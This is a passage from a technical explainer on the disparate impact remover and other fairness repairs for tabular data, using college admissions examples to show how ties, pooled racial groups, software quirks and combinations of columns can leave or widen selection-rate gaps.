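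Software that keeps tied values together can produce a worse result than an incomplete repair. *fairmodels* (Wiśniewski and Biecek, 2021) describes a package for the statistical language R that includes a geometric repair for ordered numeric features. The function's source code, *disparate impact remover*, counts the distinct values each group has in the column and uses the smallest count as the number of steps, up to 101. A yes/no column therefore has two steps, with the boundary at the middle of each group's ranking.

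The code ranks tied people by the share of their group at or below their value. Among the Black applicants, 65% have a 0, so their rank is 0.65. Because this is above the middle, the code moves all of them to the upper step, where the value is 1. Among the White applicants, the 40% with a 0 have a rank of 0.40 and keep their 0. In the repaired data, every Black applicant and 60% of White applicants therefore have a parent with a degree. The gap has grown from 25 percentage points to 40 and changed direction. The repair level makes no difference, because both groups have the same two step values.

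The documentation warns that a small number of steps will affect the data significantly. But the function checks only that a column is numeric, so it accepts yes/no features coded as zeros and ones. Anyone using the package should leave these features out of the list of columns to transform.

Ties are also common in columns that look continuous. MATLAB, a commercial program for numerical work, has included the remover since 2022. Its documentation page, MathWorks' *disparateImpactRemover*, gives an example that predicts whether people earn over $50,000 from five numeric features in the census data, including capital gains and capital losses. Of the eight people the page shows, seven have a capital gain of zero and all eight have a capital loss of zero.

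MathWorks fully repaired the five features for five racial groups and retrained the classifier. The table gives each group's disparate impact ratio with White people as the reference group.

| Group | Ratio before repair | Ratio after repair |
|---|---|---|
| American Indian and Eskimo | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 1.72 | 0.97 |
| Black | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Other | 0.67 | 0.86 |

Accuracy fell slightly, from 80.2% to 79.6%, but the ratio for Black people remained well below 0.8 after a full repair. MathWorks does not explain why. Ties could be part of the cause, as could repairing each column separately, since combinations of columns can still reveal race.

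### Categories without an order

Columns with no natural order, such as a student's intended major, can't be ranked, so Feldman and colleagues removed them from their data before the repair. They converted ordered categories to whole numbers, which works but can produce values with no meaning. If 2 stands for "some college" and 3 for "bachelor's degree", the midpoint of 2.5 is not a level of education. MathWorks repairs only continuous columns and suggests training only on continuous and ordered ones.

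Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), including three of the remover's inventors, extended the method to unordered categories in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* by matching category shares instead of ranks. To measure how much a trained model relies on a feature, directly or through proxies, their procedure removes the information about that feature from all the others and then, without retraining the model, measures how far its accuracy falls.

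For each category, the target share is the median of the groups' shares. Suppose that 40% of one group intends to study engineering, 30% nursing and 30% history, and that in another group the shares are 20%, 50% and 30%. The median of two shares is their midpoint, so the target is 30% engineering, 40% nursing and 30% history. The procedure then changes 10 of every 100 people in the first group from engineering to nursing and 10 of every 100 in the second from nursing to engineering. An optimization step finds the smallest number of changes, but the choice of individuals is arbitrary. The procedure randomly assigns categories to the few people left over from rounding.

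Adler and colleagues think this random step probably explains some remaining noise in their results on German credit data. In an audit, the randomness is a minor problem because the changed records are used only to test a model. But in admissions, the college would evaluate a real applicant on a major she did not choose.

The protected attribute, by contrast, must consist of separate groups. Adler and colleagues therefore divide a numerical attribute such as age into bins, using a standard rule for setting histogram bar widths. For the German credit data, Feldman and colleagues split people into young and old at age 25, where earlier researchers had found the most discrimination. Two people born a few months apart can belong to different groups, and the repair may move their scores in opposite directions even if the scores were equal.

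### What the software does

Programs that offer the remover differ in ways that change the repaired values. In MATLAB, the number of steps is 100 or the size of the smallest group, whichever is smaller, so a sample of 53 women and 47 men has 47 steps. MATLAB takes the ordinary median across groups, which for two groups is the midpoint, and then applies the geometric formula. The repaired value depends only on a person's group and original value, so people in the same group with the same original value get the same repaired value. MATLAB leaves missing values blank. If members of one group lack a test score more often, the blanks will still reveal some information about group membership.

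The R package also uses the midpoint for two groups, but its rounding can distort scores badly in small samples. Working through its code by hand on the ten-person example gives repaired scores of 52.5, 62.5, 62.5, 70 and 82.5 in both groups. Nobody receives the lowest target value of 45, and the second and third people in each group have the same score. Even with λ = 0, which should leave the data unchanged, the lowest score in group A rises from 50 to 60. According to the documentation, λ = 0 usually changes the data slightly. The shift is small when there are many distinct values.

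BlackBoxAuditing is a Python package that implements both the remover and the audit by Adler and colleagues. Its documentation, PyPI's *Black Box Auditing and Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*, describes a command that takes a data file, a repair level, one or more protected features and an optional list of features to leave unchanged. The documentation does not state which value the program uses as the median of two groups or how it treats ties. AIF360 uses this package to repair features, so the same uncertainty applies to it. A college can find out which median the program uses by running the ten-person example. If the third person in each group receives a repaired score of 62.5, the program uses the midpoint. A score of 55 would mean it uses the lower value, and 70 the higher.

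AIF360 accepts only one protected attribute at a time, so a user who wants to repair for race and sex together would first have to combine them into one column. After the repair, its code puts the protected attribute back into the table of features, so a classifier trained on the whole table can use that attribute directly. MATLAB also keeps the protected column when the user supplies the data as a table, and MathWorks tells users not to train on that column. Holistic AI's *disparate_impact_remover* avoids the problem by adding a group column for the repair and dropping it from the result.

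AIF360 can also restore the column with the wrong values, because it always copies back the first protected attribute in the dataset's list, even if the user repaired for a different one. If the list has race first and sex second, and the user repairs for sex, the column labeled sex ends up containing race. Until that changes, the safe course is to list only the attribute being repaired and to delete its column before training.

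The remover changes only the features, so a disparate impact ratio calculated from the dataset's labels stays the same after the repair. JorritMontijn (2025), in *disparate impact remover has no effect on disparate impact metric*, reported on GitHub that AIF360's remover seemed to be broken because the ratio for race in the Adult data was 0.6038 both with no repair and with a full repair. JorritMontijn had calculated the ratio from the labels, which in this dataset are recorded incomes. To see the repair's effect, a user has to train a classifier on the repaired features and calculate the ratio from its predictions.

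## Checking whether the group can still be recovered

After a full repair, each column has the same distribution in every group, but two columns together can still reveal a person's group, as in the earlier example of private schools and city living. Suppose applicants take a mathematics test and a verbal test, and every score is either 80 or 60. In group A, half the applicants score 80 on both tests and the rest score 60 on both. In group B, half score 80 in mathematics and 60 on the verbal test, and the rest do the reverse.

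Half of each group scores 80 on each test, so quantile repair changes nothing. But applicants in group A score 80 on both tests or neither, while those in group B score 80 on exactly one, so anyone who sees both scores can identify every applicant's group. If a college requires 80 on both tests, it selects half of group A and nobody from group B.

### Why repairing each column is not enough

Feldman and colleagues prove that a full repair hides the group when the data have a single numerical feature. The proof doesn't cover what several columns reveal in combination. Quantile repair preserves the relationships between columns because everyone keeps their rank within their group on every feature. If people in group A who rank high in mathematics also tend to rank high on the verbal test, they still do after the repair. If group B has a different pattern, that difference between the groups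 remains.

Real data would rarely separate the groups as cleanly as the two tests do, but a milder difference can still matter. Suppose a repair has given both groups the same bell-shaped distribution on each test, with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. The correlation between the two scores is 0.8 in group A and 0 in group B. The total score then averages 1000 in both groups, but its standard deviation is about 190 in group A and 141 in group B, because in group A very high scores on one test usually come with high scores on the other.

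If the college requires a total of 1200, it selects 14.6% of group A and 7.9% of group B, a disparate impact ratio of 0.54. If it requires only 800, it selects 85.4% of group A and 92.1% of group B. So the same leftover difference favors group A at a selective college and group B at one that admits most applicants.

Feldman and colleagues did test whether the group could be guessed from all the repaired features together, but they used classifiers that are poor at finding such patterns. With Gaussian naive Bayes on the Adult census data, the balanced error rate for guessing gender reached 0.5, the same as random guessing. Naive Bayes assumes that features are unrelated within each group, so it would also fail to recover the group in the two-test example.

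The other two classifiers, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. A weighted sum could beat chance in the two-test example. Guessing "group A" for everyone whose total is 160 misclassifies half of group A and nobody in group B, for a balanced error rate of 0.25. But finding the weights with the lowest error rate takes too much computation, so these classifiers minimize a simpler penalty, which in this example is lowest when both weights are zero. An error rate of 0.5 from any of the three classifiers is therefore weak evidence that a repair has hidden the group.

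### Linear correlation removal

Linear correlation removal, the straight-line method mentioned earlier, works with group averages instead of ranks. Fairlearn, a free fairness toolkit for Python, includes the method. With one feature and two groups, its formula is

new value = original value − *w* × (*s* − *s̄*)

*s* is 1 for people in group A and 0 for people in group B, *s̄* is the average of *s* (the share of people in group A), and *w* is the slope of the line that best predicts the feature from *s*. This slope equals the feature's average in group A minus its average in group B.

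In the ten-person example, the averages are 70 and 55, so *w* is 15, and *s̄* is 0.5. Everyone in group A loses 7.5 points and everyone in group B gains 7.5.

| Rank, from lowest | Group A after linear removal | Group B after linear removal | Both groups after quantile repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.5 | 47.5 | 45 |
| 2 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| 3 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 4 | 72.5 | 67.5 | 70 |
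| 5 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 82.5 |

After linear removal, both groups average 62.5, but two people from group A and one from group B still pass a cutoff of 70. Linear removal shifts every score in a group by the same amount, so it can't change how spread out the group's scores are. After quantile repair, two people from each group pass the same cutoff.

A setting called alpha controls the amount of removal, like the repair level in geometric repair. Fairlearn's user guide, *Preprocessing*, warns that a lack of correlation doesn't imply independence and recommends the method mainly for linear models. A linear model adds up the features with fixed weights, so if every feature has the same average in both groups, the model's scores do too. Groups with the same average score can still have different selection rates, as the cutoff of 70 shows.

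*Learning Fair and Interpretable Representations via Linear Orthogonalization* (He, Burghardt and Lerman, 2019) uses geometry to derive the same calculation, and its reported results show two advantages of the method. The altered features had an average correlation of over 0.99 with the originals in three datasets, and the program took less than 200 milliseconds on about 45,000 census records with 103 features.

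Linear removal also works better with several protected attributes. Ten yes/no attributes define 1,024 possible groups, and a method that matches whole distributions needs enough people in each of them. He and colleagues make this objection to a repair that Johndrow and Lum proposed in 2017, and it applies equally to quantile repair. Linear removal avoids the problem because it estimates only one slope per attribute for each feature. Its guarantee is weaker, though, because for categories such as race, He and colleagues define fairness as equal group averages rather than equal distributions.

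Readers can easily confuse the two methods because some papers credit linear correlation removal to Feldman and colleagues. Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025) do so throughout *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, although they tested Fairlearn's version. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, a proposal for documenting fairness methods, correctly list Fairlearn's correlation remover and AIF360's disparate impact remover separately. They also found that AIF360's documentation of the disparate impact remover didn't describe its approach or define the fairness it aims for, so it doesn't help users tell the two methods apart.

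### What tabular foundation models recovered

Kenfack and colleagues show how badly linear removal can fail with a strong model. They studied tabular foundation models, which are neural networks already trained on many tables. A user supplies some labeled records along with new, unlabeled ones, and the model predicts the missing labels without further training. Two of the three models, TabPFN and TabICL, were trained on artificial tables, and the third, TabDPT, on real ones.

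Five of the eight datasets came from 2018 census survey records for Alabama. The other three concerned diabetes, German credit, and whether people in a collection of face images were labeled attractive. The protected attribute was race in the diabetes data, age in the credit data and gender in the rest. For each dataset, Kenfack and colleagues averaged the results over repeated random splits into training and test records.

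They first applied full removal to both sets of records and used TabPFN and TabICL to predict each person's group. On ACSIncome, a census income dataset, TabPFN predicted gender with 77.2% accuracy from the original features and 100% accuracy after the removal. The same thing happened on all eight datasets, and TabICL was almost exactly as accurate.

A method that equalizes averages can still reveal everyone's group. Kenfack and colleagues explain that it changes each feature according to the person's group, and that the models learn to recognize the change. This can happen even with a yes/no column. In the earlier invented example, 60% of White applicants and 35% of Black applicants have a parent with a degree, so *w* is 0.25. If the two groups are equal in size, the method subtracts 0.125 from every White applicant's value and adds 0.125 to every Black applicant's. A "yes" becomes 0.875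 for White applicants and 1.125 for Black applicants, and a "no" becomes −0.125 for White applicants and 0.125 for Black applicants. Both groups now average 0.475, but they have no values in common, so anyone who reads the column can tell each applicant's race.

The same thing happens to columns of whole numbers, such as age or weekly working hours, where the digits after the decimal point can identify the group after repair. Census records consist largely of whole numbers and category codes, which probably explains the perfect guesses. A linear model can make little use of these traces, but a flexible model can use them as it would use the gender column itself.

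The table shows the guesses and the statistical parity gap, which is the difference between the two groups' selection rates in percentage points. All the figures are for TabPFN. The "altered" gap comes from applying the removal to both sets of records.

| What the model predicts | Group guessed correctly, original data | Group guessed correctly, only training data altered | Parity gap, original | Parity gap, altered |
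|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least $50,000 | 77.2% | 53.8% | 14.2 | 26.8 |
| Employment | 64.0% | 52.6% | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Change of address | 68.3% | 49.2% | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| German credit risk | 72.5% | 37.8% | 5.1 | 11.8 |
| Commute over 20 minutes | 75.9% | 53.6% | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Public health insurance | 91.4% | 57.8% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Diabetes | 80.2% | 67.8% | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Attractiveness | 84.7% | 54.8% | 14.5 | 13.2 |

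On the income data, the removal nearly doubled the gap, from 14.21 to 26.81 percentage points. The paper's main text gives the gaps as 0.14% and 0.26%, but according to its appendix, the fairness figures are multiplied by 100. The difference between the two groups' false negative rates grew even more, from 5.5 to 27.4 points. Accuracy rose slightly, from 80.8% to 81.4%, as one would expect if the model had gained a useful feature.

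Kenfack and colleagues write that the removal often makes unfairness worse. The gap grew clearly on four datasets, stayed level on one and fell slightly on three. The German credit figure is the least certain of the four increases, because the dataset has only 990 people and the results varied widely between runs. Since TabPFN could recover the group perfectly in every dataset, the differences between datasets probably depend on how much knowing the group helps it predict the label.

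The study did not test quantile repair, so none of this is direct evidence against it. A full quantile repair gives both groups the same set of values in each column, so no column on its own has such marks. A partial geometric repair can leave them, as the half repair of the ten scores showed, and a strong model could exploit them in any column with few distinct values.

### Altering only the training data

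Kenfack and colleagues also tried altering only the training data. On the income data, TabPFN's accuracy in guessing gender dropped to 53.8%, and the income predictions became fairer than with no removal. They recommend applying linear removal only to the training data when using it with these models.

Those models did make fairer predictions, but gender could still be guessed from the test records. These records were unaltered, and TabPFN had guessed gender from unaltered records with 77.2% accuracy after learning from others like them. Its accuracy fell after it learned from altered records, presumably because it had come to rely on marks that the test records lacked.

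The public health insurance data support this reading. The model's guesses were 57.8% accurate, but their F1 score was 0.1 out of 100. An F1 score that low means the model correctly identified almost nobody in one of the two groups, so it must have assigned nearly everyone to the other. A different model could still have identified people's groups from the same records.

The German credit result, 37.8%, is worse than tossing a coin, but accuracy alone can't show whether information about group membership remained. If the groups were equal in size, the result would prove that it did, because reversing every guess would make 62.2% of them correct. If one group is much smaller, a guesser that assigns everyone to it will also score below half, without using any information about them.

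Altering only the training data may achieve nothing with a simpler classifier. Suppose a classifier learns from the ten altered scores to pass everyone with at least 65. This cutoff would pass two people from each group on the altered scores, but on the original scores it passes three from group A and one from group B, the same as if the training data had not been altered. A college that follows the recommendation should therefore measure selection rates on unaltered records rather than rely on the guessing test.

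Kenfack and colleagues got better results by choosing training records than by changing them. They trained a separate model to predict each person's group, kept only the people whose group it could not predict with confidence, and used those as the labeled examples. On the income data, when TabPFN was used to predict group, the parity gap fell from 14.2 to 8.9 points and accuracy fell from 80.8% to 80.1%. The gap was smaller than with the original data on seven of the eight datasets, though often by less than the variation between runs. This approach also leaves new applicants' records as revealing of their group as before, and it discards data, which is a problem for a college with few students from some groups.

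Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) show in *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction* that knowing a model is fair can help someone guess the protected attributes of the people in its training data more accurately. Hiding race from a classifier therefore does not necessarily keep students' race private.

### Repairing features together

Since the trouble comes from treating columns separately, an obvious remedy is to repair them together. Optimal transport, the theory behind the earthmover distance, makes this possible. The procedure matches people in one group with people in the other so that the total squared distance between their records, counting all features at once, is as small as possible. It then moves everyone halfway toward their match:

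repaired record = ½ × own record + ½ × average of the matched records

The formula takes an average because one person may have several partial matches. For a single feature and two groups of equal size, it gives the same result as quantile repair with the midpoint as the target. *Optimal Transport for Fairness* (Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten, 2024) gives the general form, which can also place the target closer to one group.

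The table applies this to the two-test example, with the mathematics score first in each pair. The last two columns show causal adaptation, a different joint repair.

| Applicants | Original scores | Transport, one match each | Transport, two half matches each | Causal, mathematics first | Causal, verbal first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of group A | 80, 80 | 80, 70 | 75, 75 | 80, 80 | 80, 80 |
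| Other half of group A | 60, 60 | 60, 70 | 65, 65 | 60, 60 | 60, 60 |
| Half of group B | 80, 60 | 80, 70 | 75, 65 | 80, 80 | 60, 60 |
| Other half of group B | 60, 80 | 60, 70 | 65, 75 | 60, 60 | 80, 80 |

When each applicant is matched with just one applicant from the other group, the repair succeeds. Both groups end up with the same pairs of scores, so no rule can tell them apart, but everyone now has 70 on the verbal test. This matching is arbitrary, because every applicant in group A is 20 points away from every applicant in group B, on one test or the other. A different matching with the same total distance would have kept the differences in verbal scores and erased those in mathematics.

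If the procedure instead splits each person's match equally between the two types of applicant in the other group, the total distance is again the same, but the repair fails because group A's two scores still agree and group B's still differ. A college that requires 75 on both tests would still select half of group A and nobody from group B. Faster approximate methods for optimal transport tend to spread matches in this way. Del Barrio and colleagues avoid the averaging by splitting people into weighted records, but this can't give an applicant a single record.

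#### What joint repair needs

A joint repair needs far more data than a repair of single columns, because it requires estimating how common each combination of values is in each group. Ten features with five levels each have nearly 10 million possible combinations, so most of them would not appear among a college's few thousand applicants. The work of computing an exact solution also grows slightly faster than the cube of the number of points to match, so doubling the points multiplies the work by more than eight.

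Another difficulty is that the transport formula gives repaired values only for the people in the original matching, so a college that repaired last year's data would have no rule for this year's applicants. Langbridge and colleagues solve this by learning the repair from a small set of records and applying it to others, but they avoid the difficulty of working in many dimensions by returning to repairing one feature at a time. They also need to know or estimate the group of every person whose record they repair.

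They tried this on the Adult census data, with gender as the protected attribute and separate repairs for people with and without a college-level education. They designed the repairs on 10,000 records and applied them to 35,222 others. Their measure of the difference between men's and women's distributions (zero if they are identical) fell from 1.31 to 0.37 for weekly working hours and from 0.55 to 0.31 for age. These are good results for each feature, but the measure covers only one feature at a time, so it can't show whether gender can still be inferred from hours and age together.

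Later the same year, the same research group addressed small subgroups in *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware Data Repair Using Optimal Transport* (Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten, 2024). Their method collects records from each subgroup until another record barely changes the estimate of that subgroup's distribution. In simulations this worked even when one category made up only 2.5% of the population. The method suits an organization that can keep collecting records from a small group, which a college usually can't do with its applicants.

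Langbridge and colleagues again repaired the Adult data one feature at a time. The standard geometric repair removed over 99% of the difference between men and women in age, but it tripled the difference in capital losses. That difference was small to begin with; the group's earlier paper describes the two distributions as nearly identical before repair. Ties may be the reason for the increase, since most people have no capital losses. Their own method cut the difference in capital losses to 56% of its original size in the records used to design the repair and to 30% in new records.

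#### Causal adaptation

Causal adaptation uses a diagram of which features affect which others, and repairs each feature after the ones that affect it. For each person in group B, it works out what value someone of the same rank in group A would have, given the features already adapted. In the last two columns of the table, this makes group B's pairs of scores match group A's exactly.

The result for an individual depends on the direction of the arrow in the diagram. Say an applicant in group B has 80 in mathematics and 60 on the verbal test. If mathematics comes first, she keeps her 80, and her verbal score rises to 80 because everyone in group A with 80 in mathematics also has 80 on the verbal test. If the verbal test comes first, she keeps her 60 and her mathematics score falls to 60. The data can't show which diagram is right.

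Causal adaptation therefore needs a defensible causal diagram and enough people to estimate each feature's distribution among those with similar values of the features that precede it in the diagram. Test scores are a hard case because neither test clearly causes the other. The method is more convincing where the order is clear, as when childhood family income precedes the choice of high school.

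### Running the check

Whichever repair a college chooses, it should test whether a model can still guess the group from the repaired data. It first sets aside some records for testing and works out the repair from the rest. It then repairs both sets exactly as it would repair new applicants' records, trains the model on the records it didn't set aside, and tests it on those it did. Repairing only one set would repeat the problem in the training-only experiment, where a failed guess revealed little about the data.

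The college should give the guesser every column that the classifier will receive, including exempted features, unordered categories and blanks, but not the protected attribute. It should try models that can find combinations of features, such as a random forest and a tabular foundation model, as well as a simple linear model. The result is the lowest error rate among them, as in the test before the repair.

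The guesser should again be judged by its balanced error rate, and its training should aim to minimize that rate. Suppose that 90% of applicants are White and 10% are Black, and that a test score is missing for 5% of White applicants and 30% of Black applicants. Of every 1,000 applicants, 45 White and 30 Black applicants have no test score, so guessing "White" for everyone is still the most accurate strategy, at 90%. Guessing "Black" whenever the test score is missing gives a balanced error rate of ½ × (70% + 5%) = 0.375, far below the 0.5 of random guessing. A guesser trained for plain accuracy would not pick up this pattern, so the training should give both groups equal total weight.

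The college can compare the result with the four-fifths threshold described earlier. It can also shuffle the group labels at random, retrain the guesser, and repeat this many times to see how much the error rate varies by chance. If the error rate is 0.47 with the real labels and ranges from 0.46 to 0.54 with the shuffled ones, chance could explain the guesser's result.

If a guesser succeeds, the next step is to test each column alone. A column that reveals the group by itself points to ties, missing values or marks left by a partial repair. If every column alone gives an error rate near 0.5 but all of them together give a much lower one, the guesser is combining columns. When the college needs only the total of two tests, it can add the scores first and repair the total, so that a guesser no longer has two separate scores to combine. More generally, it can repair the classifier's output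 score instead of the features.

The college should also compare the groups' selection rates under the classifier it intends to use, on test records not used in training. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, the features still reveal the group, even if every guesser failed. Equal rates are reassuring only about that classifier at that cutoff, so a college that changes its cutoff has to compare the rates again. In the example with total scores, a cutoff of 1000 selects half of each group, but raising it to 1200 lowers the ratio of the selection rates to 0.54.

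## Why parity between two broad groups can fail inside them

Some of the software for the remover allows only two groups, so a college using it has to combine races, typically by putting White and Asian students in an "advantaged" group and everyone else in a "disadvantaged" one. The remover can give these two groups equal selection rates while the rates for the races within each group stay far apart.

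### Where the pooling happens

The method can handle any number of groups without pooling them, because its target at each rank is a median. Feldman and colleagues also defined disparate impact by comparing each group separately with the majority. They acknowledged that such comparisons ignore zero-sum effects between groups. But in their experiments, they used two racial categories. For the firefighters' exam, which only 118 people had taken, they combined the Black and Hispanic test-takers into one "non-white" category.

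AIF360 usually pools groups when the user loads the data. The user lists the privileged values of each protected attribute, and the software records a 1 for people with those values and a 0 for everyone else. If the user lists White and Asian, the remover receives a column in which Black, Hispanic and multiracial students all have a 0. Numeric columns keep their values, so a user could try giving each race its own number. That needs testing, because the package that AIF360 uses for the repair may sort those numbers into bins, as its inventors did with age.

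Holistic AI's version takes exactly two groups. Lale, an IBM library that builds on AIF360, accepts several protected attributes but still sorts people into two groups, those who belong to the reference group on every attribute and everyone else. If the reference groups are White people and men, only White men are in the first group, and White women are in the second with Black women.

MATLAB and the R package fairmodels can repair any number of groups separately. According to the package's documentation in *R/disparate_impact_remover.R*, the repair works best when the groups are similar in size.

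### Twelve applicants in four groups

Twelve applicants, three from each of four races, take a test with a pass mark of 60. The college pools the White and Asian applicants into one group and the Black and Hispanic applicants into another, then runs a full repair with the midpoint as the target.

| Group | Original scores | Scores after pooled repair | Passed before | Passed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
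| White | 55, 65, 75 | 47.5, 57.5, 65 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Asian | 60, 80, 90 | 52.5, 70, 80 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Black | 40, 45, 55 | 47.5, 52.5, 65 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Hispanic | 50, 60, 70 | 57.5, 70, 80 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

In order, the advantaged scores are 55, 60, 65, 75, 80 and 90, and the disadvantaged scores are 40, 45, 50, 55, 60 and 70. The repair replaces the two scores at each rank with their midpoint, so both pools end up with 47.5, 52.5, 57.5, 65, 70 and 80. Before the repair, five of the six advantaged applicants and two of the six disadvantaged applicants pass, a disparate impact ratio of 0.4. Afterwards, three of six pass in each pool, and the ratio is 1.

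Inside the pools, Hispanic applicants now pass at twice the rate of Black applicants, and Asian applicants at twice the rate of White applicants. The repair narrowed the widest gap, between Asian and Black applicants, from 100 percentage points to 33. But it also created a gap between White and Hispanic applicants, who used to pass at the same rate. The White rate is now half the Hispanic rate. A college that compares only the two pools would miss these differences.

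The remover ranks Black and Hispanic applicants together in one pool and preserves their order within it. Since the top half of each pool passes, a race's pass rate is the share of its members in the top half of their pool.

A pool's selection rate is the average of its groups' rates, weighted by group size. A rate of 50% could come from two equal groups at 33% and 67%, or at 0% and 100%. Small groups are the easiest to overlook. If Native American students make up 4% of the disadvantaged pool and the college selects none of them, it needs to select only 52% of the other students for the pool to reach 50%.

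*Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), which predates the remover, lists "subset targeting" among the weaknesses of statistical parity, because parity for a group doesn't imply parity for its subsets. Feldman and colleagues answer that a user can detect such cases by including the right subset in the protected attribute, but the user first has to know which subset to include.

### What the remover did to the college predictions

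Gándara and colleagues tested the remover with races pooled into broad groups, then examined the individual races within each group. Their source data contain 15,244 students, but they trained the classifiers on fewer, partly because the main analysis left out records with missing values. For any of the 27 features that was categorical, they gave each category its own yes/no column. They randomly split the records into training and test sets 30 times, each time keeping the racial composition and the share of graduates the same in both sets.

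Gándara and colleagues compared the remover with reweighting and two methods that work during training. Exponentiated gradient reduction repeatedly reweights the training examples to meet a fairness constraint, and the meta-fair classifier searches for the best classifier that satisfies a chosen fairness measure. All four methods required a yes/no protected attribute, so the researchers put White and Asian students in the privileged group and Black, Hispanic and multiracial students in the unprivileged group.

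Without mitigation, the random forest favored White and Asian students over Black and Hispanic students, as the earlier table of its predictions and errors shows. Pooling the students into these two categories hid differences within each one. All four types of classifier were more biased against Black students than against Hispanic students, especially the support vector machine and logistic regression.

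The estimates for Black, Hispanic and multiracial students are also less certain. Their gaps varied much more from one random split to another, while those for White and Asian students changed little. Gándara and colleagues attribute this to the underrepresentation of Black and Hispanic students in the data. Gándara and Anahideh's 2025 summary of the work gives somewhat different rates of wrongly predicted success: 68% for Asian, 61% for White, 32% for Hispanic and 39% for Black non-graduates. The pattern is the same, but the gap between White and Black students is 22 points instead of 32.

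The remover reduced unfairness toward all the disadvantaged groups, and it helped Black students most. It also reduced the classifier's bias in favor of White students, but it only partly reduced the bias in favor of Asian students and didn't bring every group to statistical parity. Each method that changes the data lowered accuracy by at most one or two points. The article's main text describes the remover's effects in words and box plots but doesn't give each group's selection rate after the repair, so it isn't clear how much Black students benefited.

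Asian students had a higher selection rate than White students before the repair. Their rate remains higher afterward, as one would expect, because the repair ranks the two groups together.

Reweighting had little effect. Exponentiated gradient reduction narrowed the gaps most, but worked better for Hispanic students than for Black students. Gándara and Anahideh report that training-time methods cut the share of Hispanic graduates wrongly predicted to fail, from 21% to about 2%. So even when the pools stay the same, the choice of method can affect which group inside a pool benefits most.

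#### Comparing each group with everyone else

To measure the gaps for individual races, Gándara and colleagues compared each group with all the other students combined. A smaller gap can therefore mean that the group gained, that the others lost, or both. In the twelve-applicant example, the gap between Black applicants and everyone else falls from 78 points to 22. Of that 56-point reduction, 33 points come from the Black applicant who now passes and 22 from lower pass rates among the others, with the remaining point due to rounding.

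The gap between a group and everyone else can also change when the group's own results stay the same. Two of the three Hispanic applicants pass both before and after the repair. The pass rate for everyone else falls from five of nine to four of nine, so the gap in favor of Hispanic applicants doubles from 11 points to 22.

The remover narrowed the gap in false negatives between White students and the other groups. This could mean that the classifier wrongly predicted failure for fewer graduates from the disadvantaged groups, as Gándara and colleagues plausibly conclude, or that it did so for more White graduates.

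### Why gaps remained

Gándara and colleagues explain that the remover need not produce parity for each race, because it aims at parity between two broad groups. This can be only part of the explanation, because the remover didn't equalize selection rates between the broad groups either. It only slightly reduced the bias in favor of the privileged group and was less effective at this than other methods.

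The many yes/no columns are one likely cause that Gándara and colleagues don't discuss, since quantile repair handles ties badly. The classifier may also have had access to race. The article describes the remover as changing the "other features in the model (not race/ethnicity)", which suggests that race may have been among the features. If so, the classifier could have used race directly, however well the other columns had been repaired.

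A classifier might also have recovered race from combinations of repaired columns, but there is some evidence that this wasn't the main cause. Random forests and decision trees are better than linear models at finding such combinations, so they should recover more of the removed information about race and benefit less from the repair. Yet the remover performed better with them than with linear models. Gándara and colleagues suggest instead that separating predicted graduates from non-graduates in the repaired data requires more complex boundaries than linear models can produce.

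Error rates may also differ because the same score can be more informative for some groups than for others. Education Week (2024) reported on a study which found that low college entrance exam scores can predict whether students earn degrees less accurately for Black and Hispanic students than for White students. A repair can give every group the same distribution of scores without making those scores equally informative. The classifier could then select every group at the same rate and still make more mistakes about some groups than others.

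A college could test these explanations by changing one thing at a time. It could remove race from the classifier's features, leave out the yes/no columns, or repair the five racial groups separately, and then see which change narrows the gaps.

### Repairing each race separately

The obvious remedy for pooling is to treat each race as a separate group. In the twelve-applicant example, the lowest scores in the four groups are 40, 50, 55 and 60, and their median is 52.5. The medians at the next two ranks are 62.5 and 72.5. Every group receives these three scores, so two of the three applicants in each group pass.

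Separate repair doesn't guarantee this with real data. MathWorks' census example, described earlier, repaired five racial groups separately, so pooling can't be why the ratio for Black people rose only from 0.61 to 0.67.

It also doesn't protect groups the user didn't list. Suppose that the lowest scorer of each race in the example is a woman and the other eight applicants are men. On the original scores, one of the four women (the Asian applicant with 60) and six of the eight men pass. After the separate repair by race, every race has the same pass rate, but all eight men pass and none of the women do.

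*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) discusses a related "debiasing paradox", in which reducing bias on one characteristic leaves already marginalized subgroups worse off. In its example, being a woman and caring for children are correlated, and both can lower a person's salary. Correcting only for gender may disadvantage men who care for children. The disparate impact remover could do this because it ranks such a man among other men. If men have higher values on a feature, repairing it to the midpoint between the groups lowers his value, even though childcare had already reduced it.

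#### How common the side effects are

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, measured how often this kind of harm occurs. They tested 11 methods, including the disparate impact remover, on five datasets about income, reoffending, loan default and healthcare use. Each dataset had two protected attributes, either sex and race or sex and age. They trained four types of classifier and repeated each experiment 20 times.

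When a method addressed only one attribute, fairness on the other decreased in 57.5% of scenarios on average, and the decrease was both statistically significant and large in 29.1% of scenarios. The second figure is more informative, since small random changes would produce a decrease about half the time. Both figures are averages over all the methods, so the disparate impact remover's own results could be better or worse.

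Some newer methods have smaller side effects. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) found in experiments that several methods increased bias on the unconsidered attribute by no more than 5%, while two methods that generate artificial training records, Fair-SMOTE and FairGenerate, increased it much more.

### Repairing race and sex together

A user can protect both attributes by treating each combination of race and sex as a separate group. Researchers call the resulting standard intersectional fairness. Chen and colleagues measure it as the largest difference between any two subgroups. If a classifier selects 50% of White men, 40% of non-White men, 30% of White women and 20% of non-White women, the gap is 30 percentage points.

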